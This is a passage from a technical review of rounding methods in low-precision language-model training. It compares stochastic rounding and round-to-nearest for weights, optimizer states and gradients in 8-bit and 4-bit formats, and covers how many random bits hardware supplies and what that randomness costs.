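The ranges cover six runs per method, with three orders of training data and two settings for Adam's starting state. Round-to-nearest did best in every comparison, although it left about 99.7% of the weights unchanged at a typical update. Stochastic rounding left the model worse than it started. After 512 updates the methods ranked the same, and the gap between the two rounding rules had grown from about 0.026 to about 0.037.

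The size of the E4M3 gaps can explain the damage from stochastic rounding. With Shang's scale factor, the nearest representable values to a weight of 0.02 are about 0.002 away. The learning rate was below 0.00004, so a typical update might be 0.00002, which stochastic rounding turns into a jump with probability 1%. Over 256 updates, such a weight makes two or three jumps, each a tenth of its size. These jumps bring little benefit to a nearly trained model, because its remaining updates are small and probably mostly batch noise. Round-to-nearest filters out that noise, which may also be why it beat FP32.

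Training from scratch reversed the result. In Shang's earlier 10,000-update runs on GPT-2-style models, stochastic rounding closed 89% to 92% of the gap between round-to-nearest and FP32. This agrees with *ECO*, whose round-to-nearest runs without master weights diverged. Unbiased rounding therefore matters most while the weights are still far from their final values. Shang's continuation runs are short and all start from one checkpoint, so they don't show whether round-to-nearest would stay ahead in longer ones.

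Shang also tested whether the number of lost updates could guide the choice of rounding method. A short high-precision run predicted the share of unchanged weights to within about 0.0004, but this forecast did not show that round-to-nearest would do best. The number of lost updates measures how often rounding blocks a change, but not whether the change would have helped.

### Optimizer states

The optimizer's running averages also persist from step to step, so rounding errors can build up in them. Unlike errors in the weights, these errors fade. If the average m ← 0.95m + 0.05g is rounded after every step, each error shrinks by 5% at every later step. If the values spread evenly across the gaps, the accumulated noise from stochastic rounding levels off at about 1.3Δ.

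Round-to-nearest can leave a larger error. The average stops moving once 0.05|g − m| falls below Δ/2, so m can stay up to 10Δ away from a steady gradient g. In an 8-bit integer format whose 256 values span a block's full range, 10Δ is about 4% of the range. The error is usually smaller because batch noise can push m past the rounding threshold.

*CLEAN* (Rakhshan, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) uses stochastic rounding for this reason. Its optimizer, Clean, tracks how the gradients of different weights vary together, and saves memory by keeping only the strongest patterns. A compressed version, Q-Clean, uses stochastic rounding to store the gradient averages and the matrices that describe these patterns as 8-bit integers, with a separate scale for each block of 256 entries.

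Q-Clean rounds the averages of squared gradients differently, to the nearest of 256 unevenly spaced levels, most of which are close to zero. These averages are never negative and range over many orders of magnitude, and training diverged when Rakhshan and colleagues used evenly spaced levels for them.

On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Q-Clean reduced the optimizer's memory from 4.48 to 1.28 gigabytes and raised perplexity from 11.65 to 12.10. AdamW reached 12.12 with 5.11 gigabytes. Rakhshan and colleagues did not run Q-Clean with round-to-nearest throughout, so these results don't show how much stochastic rounding contributed. Round-to-nearest did better than stochastic rounding in the earlier test on Muon's 4-bit momentum.

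## Rounding gradients in 8-bit and 4-bit training

In 4-bit training of language models, stochastic rounding helps when applied to gradients in the backward pass but usually does harm in the forward pass. Two studies from 2025 support this. Chmiel and colleagues changed one rounding at a time in a small model, and NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The size of the benefit depends on the format, the length of the run and the treatment of outliers. Much 8-bit training seems to work adequately with round-to-nearest.

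### Six rounded operands

Training a layer takes three matrix products. Let W be the layer's weights, a the activations that enter it, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If the computer rounds both inputs of every product, it calculates

output = Q(W)·Q(a)

gradient for the previous layer = Q(Wᵀ)·Q(δ)

gradient for the weights = Q(δ)·Q(aᵀ)

Each of the three arrays enters two products, which makes six operands. The rounding rule can differ between operands, even when they are copies of the same array.

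Chmiel and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter Llama-style model in NVFP4. In each run they used stochastic rounding for one operand and round-to-nearest for the other five. The table shows their results alongside the rule NVIDIA chose for its 12-billion-parameter model.

| Product | Operand | Effect of stochastic rounding on training loss, 350M model | NVIDIA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Weights | Raised it | Nearest |
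| Output | Activations | Raised it | Nearest |
| Gradient for the previous layer | Weights | Raised it | Nearest |
| Gradient for the previous layer | δ | Lowered it | Stochastic |
| Gradient for the weights | δ | Lowered it | Stochastic |
| Gradient for the weights | Activations | Lowered it | Nearest |

The theory in the earlier sections explains most of this pattern. In the forward pass, activation functions turn rounding noise into bias, so the extra noise from stochastic rounding brings little benefit. In the backward pass, round-to-nearest can reproduce the weights used in the forward pass, so that the gradient is computed for the same network. Stochastically rounded weights would instead average to the unrounded weights.

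Averaging over tokens probably explains why the backward pass tolerates the noise in δ. Each step of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run processed 736 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so every entry of a weight gradient was an average over about 6 million tokens. If the rounding errors are independent, the noise in that average is about 2,500 times smaller than the noise from one token. Averaging does not reduce a bias that the tokens share or an error in a rounded weight.

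### The 12-billion-parameter run

Besides rounding δ stochastically, NVIDIA's researchers kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. They gave each square block of weights a single scale so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded weights. They also applied a random rotation to both operands of the weight-gradient product to spread outliers over many entries.

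The 4-bit model's validation loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% when the learning rate fell at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

To measure each component's contribution, they resumed training from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens with one component removed at a time. Removing any of them, including stochastic rounding, made the loss worse. They call stochastic rounding of gradients essential for convergence at this size and report that both backward products need it.

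In a smaller model with 1.2 billion parameters, training was stable with stochastic rounding of the gradients but diverged with stochastic rounding of the activations or the weights. However, with every linear layer in FP4, training eventually diverged even with stochastic rounding. With the last four blocks of layers in BF16, the same model converged with round-to-nearest everywhere. The divergence in that model therefore came mainly from the last layers, which needed more range and precision than FP4 offers, and not from biased rounding.

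### Where the studies disagree

Chmiel and colleagues found that stochastic rounding of the activations in the weight-gradient product lowers the loss. NVIDIA's researchers saw little gain from stochastically rounding all the backward operands instead of only δ. However, those operands include the weights, for which Chmiel and colleagues found stochastic rounding harmful, so harm from rounding the weights could have cancelled out a benefit from rounding the activations.

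There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that ordinary stochastic rounding is right for this operand. The forward pass multiplies the weights by activations rounded to nearest, so the exact gradient of the rounded network contains those same rounded activations. A fresh stochastic rounding of the original activations equals the unrounded ones on average, so it removes one bias relative to the unrounded network but does not give an unbiased gradient for the rounded one.

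The two groups also disagree about the small loss gap at the end of training. Chmiel and colleagues attribute it to the FP4 backward pass. After 200 billion tokens, their 7-billion-parameter FP4 model averaged 57.4% on six benchmarks, against 57.9% for BF16. They then trained it for another 20 billion tokens with the forward pass in FP4 and the backward pass in BF16. The average rose to 58.8%, compared with 58.0% for a BF16 model trained for the same number of tokens, and the gap in training loss closed.

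NVIDIA's researchers ran a similar test on the 12-billion-parameter model, switching one pass at a time to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens. Switching the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, but switching the backward pass did not reduce it.

The recipes differ in ways that could explain this. NVIDIA's random rotations had already reduced the error in the weight gradients, whereas Chmiel and colleagues didn't use rotations. They also reset the learning rate when they changed the precision, which may have contributed to the recovery. Neither group tried the other's recipe on its own model. The choice also matters in practice, because a model that finishes with a BF16 forward pass has adapted to BF16 weights, while one that finishes with an FP4 forward pass is ready to run in 4 bits.

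*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) uses even less stochastic rounding. It stochastically rounds δ only in the product that passes the gradient to the previous layer, and uses round-to-nearest after a fixed rotation for the weight gradient. An error in that product reaches every earlier layer, while an error in the weight gradient affects only one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe in MXFP4 on 160 billion tokens ended with a training loss 2.11% above that of BF16, compared with 1.34% for NVIDIA's NVFP4 software. The two runs used different formats, so they don't isolate the effect of the rounding rule, and 160 billion tokens may be too few to reveal a slow accumulation of bias.

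### How much gradient noise is too much

Chmiel and colleagues also calculated when rounding noise in the gradient becomes costly. Suppose the gradient is exact apart from unbiased noise with variance σ_q² in each of its d entries, and the loss has the same curvature λ in every direction. With the best possible learning rate, the expected fall in the loss per step is

(‖∇F‖²/2λ) / (1 + r), where r = dσ_q²/‖∇F‖²

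The ratio r is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the gradient. They place the critical point at r = 1/3, where the typical gradient entry is √3 times the noise. When the gradient is smaller than that relative to the noise, they write, "training no longer yields effective loss reduction".

The formula gives a milder result. Additional noise reduces progress fastest at r = 1/3, but a step there still makes 75% of the progress it would make without noise. At twice the critical noise size (r = 4/3), it still makes 43%.

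The formula assumes that the learning rate falls as the noise grows. If it stays at 1/λ, progress is proportional to 1 − r and stops when the noise is as long as the gradient. That may be why training stalled in the simulation with noise at twice the critical size. In a language model with 60 million parameters, raising the precision of the gradients at step 1,000 lifted the gradient above the √3 threshold, and the loss gap to full precision closed immediately. This supports the idea that gradient noise can limit training, but it doesn't test whether √3 is the right threshold.

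### Underflow and outliers

Many of the benefits that papers attribute to unbiased rounding come from preserving small numbers that would otherwise underflow, meaning that they round to zero. In FP4, round-to-nearest makes every entry underflow if its magnitude is below 1/24 of the largest in its block. In a block of 16 normally distributed entries, about 7% underflow, but about a third do if the block contains an outlier of ten standard deviations.

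Suppose a weight's gradient is the sum of δ over 16 tokens, each with an activation of 1. One token has δ = 6 and the other fifteen have δ = −0.2, so the exact sum is 3. With a scale of 1, −0.2 lies between the representable values −0.5 and 0. Round-to-nearest keeps the 6 and rounds the rest to 0, which doubles the gradient to 6. Stochastic rounding turns each −0.2 into −0.5 with probability 0.4 and into 0 otherwise, so the sum averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

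A third solution is to rotate the numbers, usually with a Hadamard transform, which replaces 16 numbers with 16 sums. Each sum adds all the numbers with a different pattern of plus and minus signs and divides the total by 4. In the example, one sum is 0.75 and the other fifteen are 1.55, so no outlier remains. With the scale set so that 1.55 maps to 6, round-to-nearest changes 0.75 to 0.775 and leaves the others unchanged.

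The same transform turns the sixteen activations into one 4 and fifteen zeros. The product is 4 × 0.775 = 3.1, close to the exact 3, although every rounding was deterministic. The transform preserves the sum of products when both operands go through it, so there is no need to undo it. Training recipes also flip the signs of the inputs at random before the transform, so that outliers in an unlucky pattern don't remain after it.

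Tseng, Yu and Park (2025) compared these remedies in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, keeping the forward pass in BF16 and running both backward products in MXFP4. The table gives the final validation loss for different ways of rounding the backward pass. A dash means they reported no such run.

| Backward pass | 345M parameters, 33B tokens | 1.3B parameters, 42B tokens | 1.3B parameters, 210B tokens |
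|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.49 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| MXFP4, nearest | 2.60 | 2.40 | – |
| MXFP4, nearest after rotation | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| MXFP4, stochastic | – | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| MXFP4, stochastic after rotation | 2.51 | 2.32 | 2.29 |

In the shorter runs, rotation alone recovered more than 80% of the performance lost to round-to-nearest, so outliers caused most of the degradation. Unbiased rounding showed a clear benefit only in the run of 210 billion tokens, where both stochastic methods matched BF16 and round-to-nearest after rotation ended about 0.1 worse in perplexity. This fits the convergence bounds, in which the bias term matters most late in training.

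Training with unbiased rounding can still start slowly. The run with stochastic rounding but no rotation converged more slowly at first than the run with both, although it caught up by the end. Tseng and colleagues suspect that stochastic rounding still rounds many small entries to zero at each step, even though it preserves their values on average.

### Clipping and the range of the scales

Stochastic rounding cannot correct a number outside the format's range. The standard conversion to MXFP4 chooses a power-of-two scale that leaves the largest entry of a block between 4 and 8, but the largest FP4 value is 6. Tseng and colleagues found that this clips roughly 3% of entries in a wide range of matrices. They multiply every entry by 3/4 before rounding, which keeps the largest below 6, and then multiply the product of the two operands by 16/9 to undo the scaling.

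The scales can also go out of range, because NVFP4 stores each block's scale in E4M3, which covers a limited span of magnitudes. If a block's entries are so small that its scale rounds to zero, all 16 become zero, and stochastic rounding of the entries cannot recover them. NVFP4 therefore adds a 32-bit scale for the whole array.

*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVFP4 training diverged without it, whether the runs used stochastic rounding, rotation, both or neither.

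They mainly studied HiFloat4, a format from Huawei. It uses two fraction bits per number instead of one, and 64 numbers share scales at three levels. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with each format, simulating the 4-bit arithmetic in BF16. The table shows how much higher the loss was than with BF16 training, in percent.

| Format and other techniques | Gradients to nearest | Gradients stochastic |
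|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, rotation, scaling that avoids clipping | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| NVFP4, rotation, scale for the whole array | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| HiFloat4, no other technique | 1.55 | 6.11 |

Rotation improved HiFloat4 to 1.19%, the best result for any format, but adding stochastic rounding to the rotation made it worse than using neither. Taghian and colleagues conclude that stochastic rounding is necessary for MXFP4 and harmful for HiFloat4. They measured a gain of only 0.04 points for MXFP4, which is too small to show that it is necessary. The harm to HiFloat4 is much clearer. They explain that HiFloat4's scales already preserve the small values that stochastic rounding would recover, so it only adds noise. That explains why the benefit vanishes, but not why the noise worsens the result by 4.56 points in this format and does no harm in the other two. The runs were also short, and Tseng and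 colleagues needed 210 billion tokens to see a clear benefit from unbiasedness.

Changing the format of the scales can also extend the range. Scales are never negative, so the sign bit in E4M3 is wasted. UE5M3 uses it as a fifth exponent bit, which raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440 and makes the smallest 256 times smaller. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* reports single runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens. All the 4-bit runs used stochastic rounding only for δ.

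| Training run | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.265 |
| UE5M3 scales, with rotation and some BF16 layers | 2.290 |
| UE5M3 scales, without either | 2.309 |
| NVFP4, with rotation and some BF16 layers | 2.347 |
| NVFP4, without either | 2.442 |

After the first 2,500 steps, the last run in the table had 205 losses above 3, while the UE5M3 run without rotation or BF16 layers had none. Both used the same rule for rounding gradients, so unbiased rounding did not prevent the instability. The wider scales probably explain the difference, though the two recipes also differed in how often they updated the scale of the whole array and in how they simulated or ran the matrix products.

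### MS-EDEN

Stochastic rounding has roughly twice the squared error of round-to-nearest when inputs are spread evenly between grid values, as calculated earlier. The increase is larger in NVFP4. For normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, measured a mean squared error of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for round-to-nearest. Their own method, MS-EDEN, has an error of 0.0094 and is still unbiased, at least in theory. It randomizes the rotation and the scale but rounds the individual numbers deterministically.

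The method splits the gradient into chunks of 128 entries. It approximates a random rotation of each chunk by flipping some of the signs at random and applying a Hadamard transform. It then rounds the rotated entries to the nearest NVFP4 values, with one scale for every 16 entries. The scale is slightly smaller than usual, which clips a few entries but lowers the average error.

The error from round-to-nearest has a component parallel to the original vector and a component perpendicular to it. If the vector is rotated uniformly at random before rounding and rotated back afterward, the perpendicular component averages to zero, because all perpendicular directions are equally likely. The parallel component does not cancel, so a bias remains that makes the rounded vector too short or too long on average.

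MS-EDEN corrects the length with a factor for each group of 16 entries. If x is the rotated group and Q(x) its rounded version, the factor is

S = ⟨x, x⟩ / ⟨x, Q(x)⟩

For example, rounding the two-entry group x = (1.2, 0.9) to the nearest whole numbers gives (1, 1). The correction factor is 2.25/2.1 = 1.071, so the corrected vector is (1.071, 1.071). Its error, (−0.129, 0.171), is perpendicular to x.

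The correction factor comes from EDEN, a method that Shay Vargaftik and colleagues designed in 2022 for sending vectors between computers. EDEN stores the factor in high precision, but in NVFP4 it would have to fit into the E4M3 scale. In practice the factor lies between 0.94 and 1.06, while neighbouring E4M3 values are at least 6% apart, so round-to-nearest would usually discard the correction.

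MS-EDEN therefore multiplies the scale by the factor and rounds the result stochastically. If the old scale was 1, the new one should be 1.071, which lies between the E4M3 values 1 and 1.125. Stochastic rounding picks 1.125 with probability 0.57 and 1 otherwise, so the average is correct. This adds little variance because E4M3 values are closely spaced. For a typical scale, the added variance is about 0.0014 times the squared size of the numbers, compared with 0.0235 for rounding the numbers themselves stochastically.

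The theoretical guarantee for Hadamard transforms holds only as the number of entries grows without limit, and the implementation uses the same random signs for every chunk of an array. Panferov and colleagues therefore checked for bias directly. They repeated the backward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model many times on the same batch, with new random draws each time, and averaged the gradients. The average's squared distance from the exact gradient kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions, as expected if no bias remains.

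The same test exposed a bias in the Four Over Six method, which rounds each block with two candidate scales and keeps the result with the smaller error. Choosing after the random draw biases the average, even if each candidate is unbiased. Suppose the computer stochastically rounds 0.3 to a whole number twice and keeps the closer result. It keeps 1 only if both draws give 1, which happens 9% of the time, so the average is 0.09 instead of 0.3.

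### Training with MS-EDEN

Quartet II is a complete training recipe that uses MS-EDEN for both operands of both products in the backward pass. The backward pass starts from the rounded weights and activations saved by the forward pass, so it estimates the gradient of the quantized network. The forward pass uses round-to-nearest and Four Over Six, since the bias from choosing the better scale does much less harm there than in the backward pass.

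Panferov and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's recipe, with Four Over Six in both passes, and with TetraJet-v2, which rounds stochastically after rotation in both backward products. The table shows how much higher each method's final validation loss was than BF16's.

| Method | 560M parameters, 11B tokens | 1.9B parameters, 38B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe | 1.56% | 1.92% |
| Four Over Six | 1.51% | 1.76% |
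| TetraJet-v2 | 1.72% | 1.72% |
| Quartet II | 1.26% | 1.44% |

Three repeated runs of Quartet II varied by less than 0.1 points, so its lower loss is probably not due to chance. Benchmark scores did not differ significantly between the 4-bit methods.

Quartet II also has a better forward pass than NVIDIA's recipe, so MS-EDEN is not the only reason it does better. In separate runs on models with 30 million to 200 million parameters, Panferov and colleagues kept the forward pass in high precision and rounded only the backward pass. MS-EDEN beat stochastic rounding in every arrangement where both could be used.

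Reducing the squared error in the gradients by a factor of 2.5 closed only about a sixth of the gap between BF16 and the best competitor. This is consistent with NVIDIA's finding that most of the remaining loss comes from the forward pass, where nobody has a comparable remedy.

### A bias in length

In statistics, shrinkage is a systematic pull towards zero, and Hu lists shrinkage bias among the effects that recent studies of FP4 training examine. Underflow and clipping both cause shrinkage because they only reduce a number's magnitude. The correction factor S in MS-EDEN measures the net effect on a block. It is above 1 if rounding has shortened the block and below 1 if rounding has lengthened it.

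Shrinkage can compound in the backward pass because each layer rounds the gradient it receives before passing it on. If 50 layers each shortened the gradient by 2%, it would reach the bottom with 36% of its correct length. Skip connections in language models limit this effect by carrying part of the gradient past each layer without rounding.

Adam limits the effect further because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels most of any shrinkage by a constant factor. Rounding to nearest after a random rotation leaves mostly this kind of bias, which may be why rotation alone came so close to unbiased rounding in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues.

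Rounding can also cause serious errors while barely changing a vector's length. In the earlier example with one δ of 6 and fifteen of −0.2, round-to-nearest reduces the length of the block by less than 1%, and S is 1.017, but the gradient for the weight doubles. Correcting the length without rotating first would make this worse, because it would scale up the only entry not rounded to zero.

### Fewer bits and larger batches

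In Liu and colleagues' work on larger batches, removing one bit required at most four times the batch size in theory and about twice in practice.

Sampling noise explains the difference. Let σ² be the variance from choosing a random batch and σ_Q² the variance from rounding at the higher precision, both for one sample. After removing a bit, the batch has to grow by the factor

(σ² + 4σ_Q²) / (σ² + σ_Q²)

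This is close to 4 if rounding noise dominates, close to 1 if sampling noise dominates, and exactly 2 when the rounding noise is half the sampling noise.

Their tests on BERT-base match the doubling rule well. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The formats have four exponent bits and zero to two fraction bits.

| Fraction bits | Batch 16 | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 | Batch 256 |
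|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 79.3 |

With no fraction bits and a batch of 128, accuracy was 71.7%, close to the 71.2% with one fraction bit and a batch of 64. Most other such pairs differ by no more than about one point.

The rule did not hold on RTE, a much smaller benchmark of the same kind, where accuracy stayed between 45% and 55% whatever the batch size or precision. On the larger benchmark, as in the GSM8K tests, larger batches improved accuracy at every precision, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from suppressing rounding noise.

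Liu and colleagues suggest making this tradeoff on phones and laptops, where chips can do many more 8-bit operations than 32-bit ones. A device without enough memory for a large batch can process several small ones and add up their gradients before updating the weights, though each update then requires more computation.

### Why 8-bit training can use round-to-nearest

Eight-bit floating-point formats largely avoid underflow. E4M3, for example, rounds an entry to zero only if it is more than about 459,000 times smaller than the largest. For bell-shaped data with an outlier of ten standard deviations, fewer than one entry in 50,000 underflows, compared with about a third in FP4. Tseng and colleagues point out that many recipes use E5M2, which has even more range but one fewer fraction bit, for the backward pass.

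The remaining errors are at most about 6% of each number. Differences between tokens act as dithering, like the batch noise in the earlier example, so the errors tend to average out over the millions of products in a weight gradient. They cancel less in FP4 because much of a block can fall in the interval around zero, where every entry is rounded to zero.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. NVIDIA's researchers trained their 8-bit baseline in E4M3 for 10 trillion tokens, and Chmiel and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model in FP8. Both 8-bit runs succeeded, but neither study compared rounding rules at that precision. The Google comparison described earlier did find an advantage for stochastic rounding with 8-bit gradients, but it used evenly spaced integers, which underflow once an entry is about 254 times smaller than the largest.

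NVIDIA's researchers report that clipping has also caused convergence problems in the 8-bit format MXFP8, whose scales must be powers of two, and that rounding the scale up avoids them. A larger scale makes the grid coarser for every other number in the block, but this matters little when the format has three fraction bits. In MXFP4, the same rule can leave the two largest values, 4 and 6, unused, so the block has only five positive values left. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more training tokens in MXFP4 than in NVFP4 to reach the same loss, with stochastic rounding of the gradients in both.

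## Whether real implementations are unbiased

A computer can round without bias if it has enough random bits, draws a new threshold for every number and never clips. But random numbers take time and circuitry to produce, so chip designers and programmers limit how much randomness they use. Some of these shortcuts are harmless, but others have made training diverge, including one whose average error per rounding was only about 0.03 of a grid step.

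### Few random bits

Most implementations add random bits to the digits that they are about to drop, then truncate. Suppose a number has covered a fraction q of the gap between two grid values. With N random bits, the simplest scheme draws a whole number n from 0 to 2^N − 1 and rounds up if

q + n/2^N ≥ 1

For a given n, this rounds up a share n/2^N of the inputs spread evenly across the gap. The average share over all values of n is

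(0 + 1 + … + (2^N − 1)) / 4^N = ½ − 2^−(N+1)

The correct share is ½, so the average result is too low by 2^−(N+1) of a gap. With N = 2, the added noise is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which averages 0.375 instead of 0.5, so the bias is −0.125 of a gap. Fitzgibbon and Felix simulated this case with 5,000 roundings per input and measured a bias of −0.124.

They propose two corrections. The cheaper one adds half a unit to n, so that the noise averages exactly ½:

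q + (n + ½)/2^N ≥ 1

The table shows how often each scheme rounds up with two random bits.

| Fraction of the gap covered | Correct chance | Simplest scheme | With the half-step shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 100% |

The shift does not make every row correct, but its errors cancel across the gap.

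Real inputs also have limited precision. If the input has D more significand bits than the output, the simplest scheme with N random bits has an average bias of (2^−D − 2^−N)/2, which is zero when N = D. Converting FP32 to BF16 drops 16 bits, so 16 random bits make the rounding unbiased. With fewer random bits than dropped bits, the half-step shift leaves an upward bias of 2^−(D+1), because some inputs fall exactly on a threshold and the rule always rounds them up.

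The other correction handles these ties by first rounding the input to N extra bits (to nearest, with ties to even) and then applying the simplest scheme, which is exact for such inputs. The two corrections give the same chance of rounding up for every input that is not a tie.

Both are unbiased only on average over inputs spread evenly across a gap, which is not enough for a convergence proof. For a single input, the bias can reach 2^−(N+1) of a gap, so for d entries on a fixed grid the squared bias is at most dΔ²/4^(N+1). With no random bits, the half-step shift becomes round-to-nearest and the bound is the usual dΔ²/4. Each random bit lowers the bound by a factor of four.

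### Training with three random bits

Fitzgibbon and Felix tested the schemes on a language model with about 10 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They stored the weights in an 8-bit format with the precision of E4M3, kept no master copy, and rounded after every update with three random bits. Gradients and updates used 16 bits. They then repeated the experiment with 354 million parameters and stopped after 30,000 steps.

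| Rounding of the stored weights | 10 million parameters | 354 million parameters, final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit weights) | Reached its best loss, then overfitted | 2.74 |
| Round-to-nearest | Stagnated | – |
| Simplest scheme | Diverged | 4.06 |
| Half-step shift | Converged | 3.14 |
| Rounding to three extra bits first | Converged | 3.14 |

On the small model, the corrected schemes ended slightly below the best loss of the 16-bit run. Fitzgibbon and Felix attribute this to a regularizing effect that they expect only in small experiments. On the larger model, the corrections closed about 70% of the gap between the simplest scheme and 16-bit weights, but the remaining difference of 0.40 in loss means a perplexity about 50% higher. They had not tuned the training settings for 8-bit weights. They also did not test four random bits, which would have been exact for their inputs, so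 the remaining gap may come entirely from the coarse 8-bit grid.

The size of the average bias cannot explain why only the simplest scheme failed. According to the formulas, with three random bits and four dropped digits, that scheme has a bias of −1/32 of a gap and the half-step shift has a bias of +1/32. Yet the shift did as well as the scheme with no average bias.

The direction of the bias may matter more than its size. The rounding rule applies to a number's magnitude, so the simplest scheme pulls weights towards zero. If a weight's magnitude should grow by 1/16 of a gap, it never does. If it should shrink by 1/16 of a gap, it drops by a full gap with probability 1/8, twice as often as it should. The half-step shift has the opposite asymmetry.

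### How many random bits are enough

The bias matters more the longer the errors accumulate. Filip and co-authors proved that, with r random bits, the average result of the simplest scheme is the input truncated to r extra digits. Each rounding error is then the sum of a random part, which averages zero, and a small truncation error, which does not. For a running sum of n numbers, this gives an error bound proportional to

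√n·u_p + n·u_{p+r}, with u_k = 2^(1−k)

where p is the number of significand bits in the output format. The first term is the usual √n bound for exact stochastic rounding. The second covers the worst case, in which every truncation error has the same sign. It starts out 2^r times smaller than u_p but grows in proportion to n, so it catches up when n reaches 4^r.

Their rule of thumb is therefore to use at least (log₂n)/2 random bits for n additions. This gives three bits for 64 additions, eight for about 65,000 and sixteen for about 4.3 billion.

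They tested the rule by training ResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 64,000 steps, with the weights and momentum stored in BF16. The rule gives eight bits for that number of steps.

| Rounding | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 92.85% |
| BF16, nearest | 91.68% |
| BF16, 3 random bits | about 83%, unstable |
| BF16, 8 random bits | 92.86% |
| BF16, 12 random bits | 92.93% |
| BF16, 15 random bits | 92.99% |

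Three random bits did far worse than round-to-nearest, which uses none. With so few bits, the simplest scheme is close to plain truncation, which always rounds towards zero, whereas round-to-nearest errs in both directions. Gradient descent on the Rosenbrock function in FP16 gave similar results. Over 5,000 steps, three random bits left large errors, and the improvement from adding bits levelled off around the predicted seven.

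The rule may be stricter than necessary if the hardware corrects the average bias. Filip and co-authors note that rounding to nearest at the extra digits, instead of truncating, only halves their worst-case bound on the bias. In practice, though, the errors would then have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

Pairwise summation needs fewer bits, because each value in a sum of a million numbers goes through only about 20 additions. In a follow-up analysis, Filip and co-authors found that about log₂(20)/2 bits suffice, which rounds up to three, compared with ten for a running sum.

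Current chips mostly use plenty of random bits for stochastic rounding. According to Filip and co-authors, Tesla's D1, AMD's MI300 and Graphcore's processors use enough to convert FP32 numbers without bias. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also use enough when converting to 16-bit formats, but seem to use 16 random bits for all shorter formats. Converting FP32 to E4M3 drops 20 binary digits, so Blackwell would ignore the last four, leaving a bias of at most 1/65,536 of the gap between adjacent E4M3 numbers. Amazon has not published how many random bits its Trainium chips use.

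Research designs often use fewer random bits. The survey by El Arar and colleagues describes a unit that rounds 16-bit integers to 8 bits with three random bits, although exactly unbiased rounding would need eight.

Even a chip that supplies many random bits cannot perform exact stochastic rounding for every operation. The sum of a very large and a very small BF16 number can have about 250 bits beyond the format's precision, and exact rounding would need a random bit for each. Additions can therefore only approximate the rounding in proofs that assume exact draws.

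A standard may settle which shortcuts are acceptable. IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) was still a draft in June 2026. Filip and co-authors report that it specifies three kinds of stochastic rounding with limited random bits, which trade bias against circuit complexity.

### What randomness costs

A dedicated rounding circuit needs little hardware. Liu and colleagues estimated what it takes to convert FP32 to E4M3 on a reprogrammable chip, whose building blocks are small lookup tables. Round-to-nearest took nine tables, and stochastic rounding with a 6-bit random number generator took nine tables and six extra registers. A single E4M3 multiply-add unit takes 223 tables and 140 registers, and an array of 256 such units needs only 32 rounding circuits.

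This estimate assumes a weak generator. A 6-bit shift register repeats its sequence after at most 63 draws, but by the rule of thumb six bits are enough for chains of about 4,000 roundings. Fitzgibbon and Felix studied the number of random bits, not their quality, so they did not show that their corrections work with such a generator.

Stochastic rounding can make up for the extra hardware it needs if it allows a shorter format. *A Stochastic Rounding-Enabled Low-Precision Floating-Point MAC for DNN Training* (2024) presents a multiply-add unit that accumulates in 12 bits with stochastic rounding. Even with more random bits, the unit was 29% faster than an FP16 unit and about 13% smaller.

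Stochastic rounding adds much more computing time when software has to generate the random numbers. AI chips multiply matrices on dedicated units but generate random numbers on slower vector units, which process arrays entry by entry. On Google's TPU v5p, Wang and colleagues found that generating separate 32-bit random numbers added 120 to 133 vector operations for each gradient entry. For the smallest network block they tried, these operations took more than half of the computing time, and 8-bit training with stochastic rounding ran at 0.58 times the speed of BF16.

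Stochastic rounding slows larger blocks less because matrix multiplication takes up more of their time. Compared with BF16, the largest block ran 1.66 times as fast with stochastic rounding and 1.81 times as fast with round-to-nearest. A full training step of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 3.86 seconds in BF16, 2.93 seconds in 8 bits with round-to-nearest and 3.35 seconds in 8 bits with stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding thus cancelled almost half of the time that 8-bit arithmetic saved.

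NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have instructions that round stochastically, but software still has to supply the random bits. The simplest way to avoid most of this work is to reuse each random number.

### One threshold for many entries

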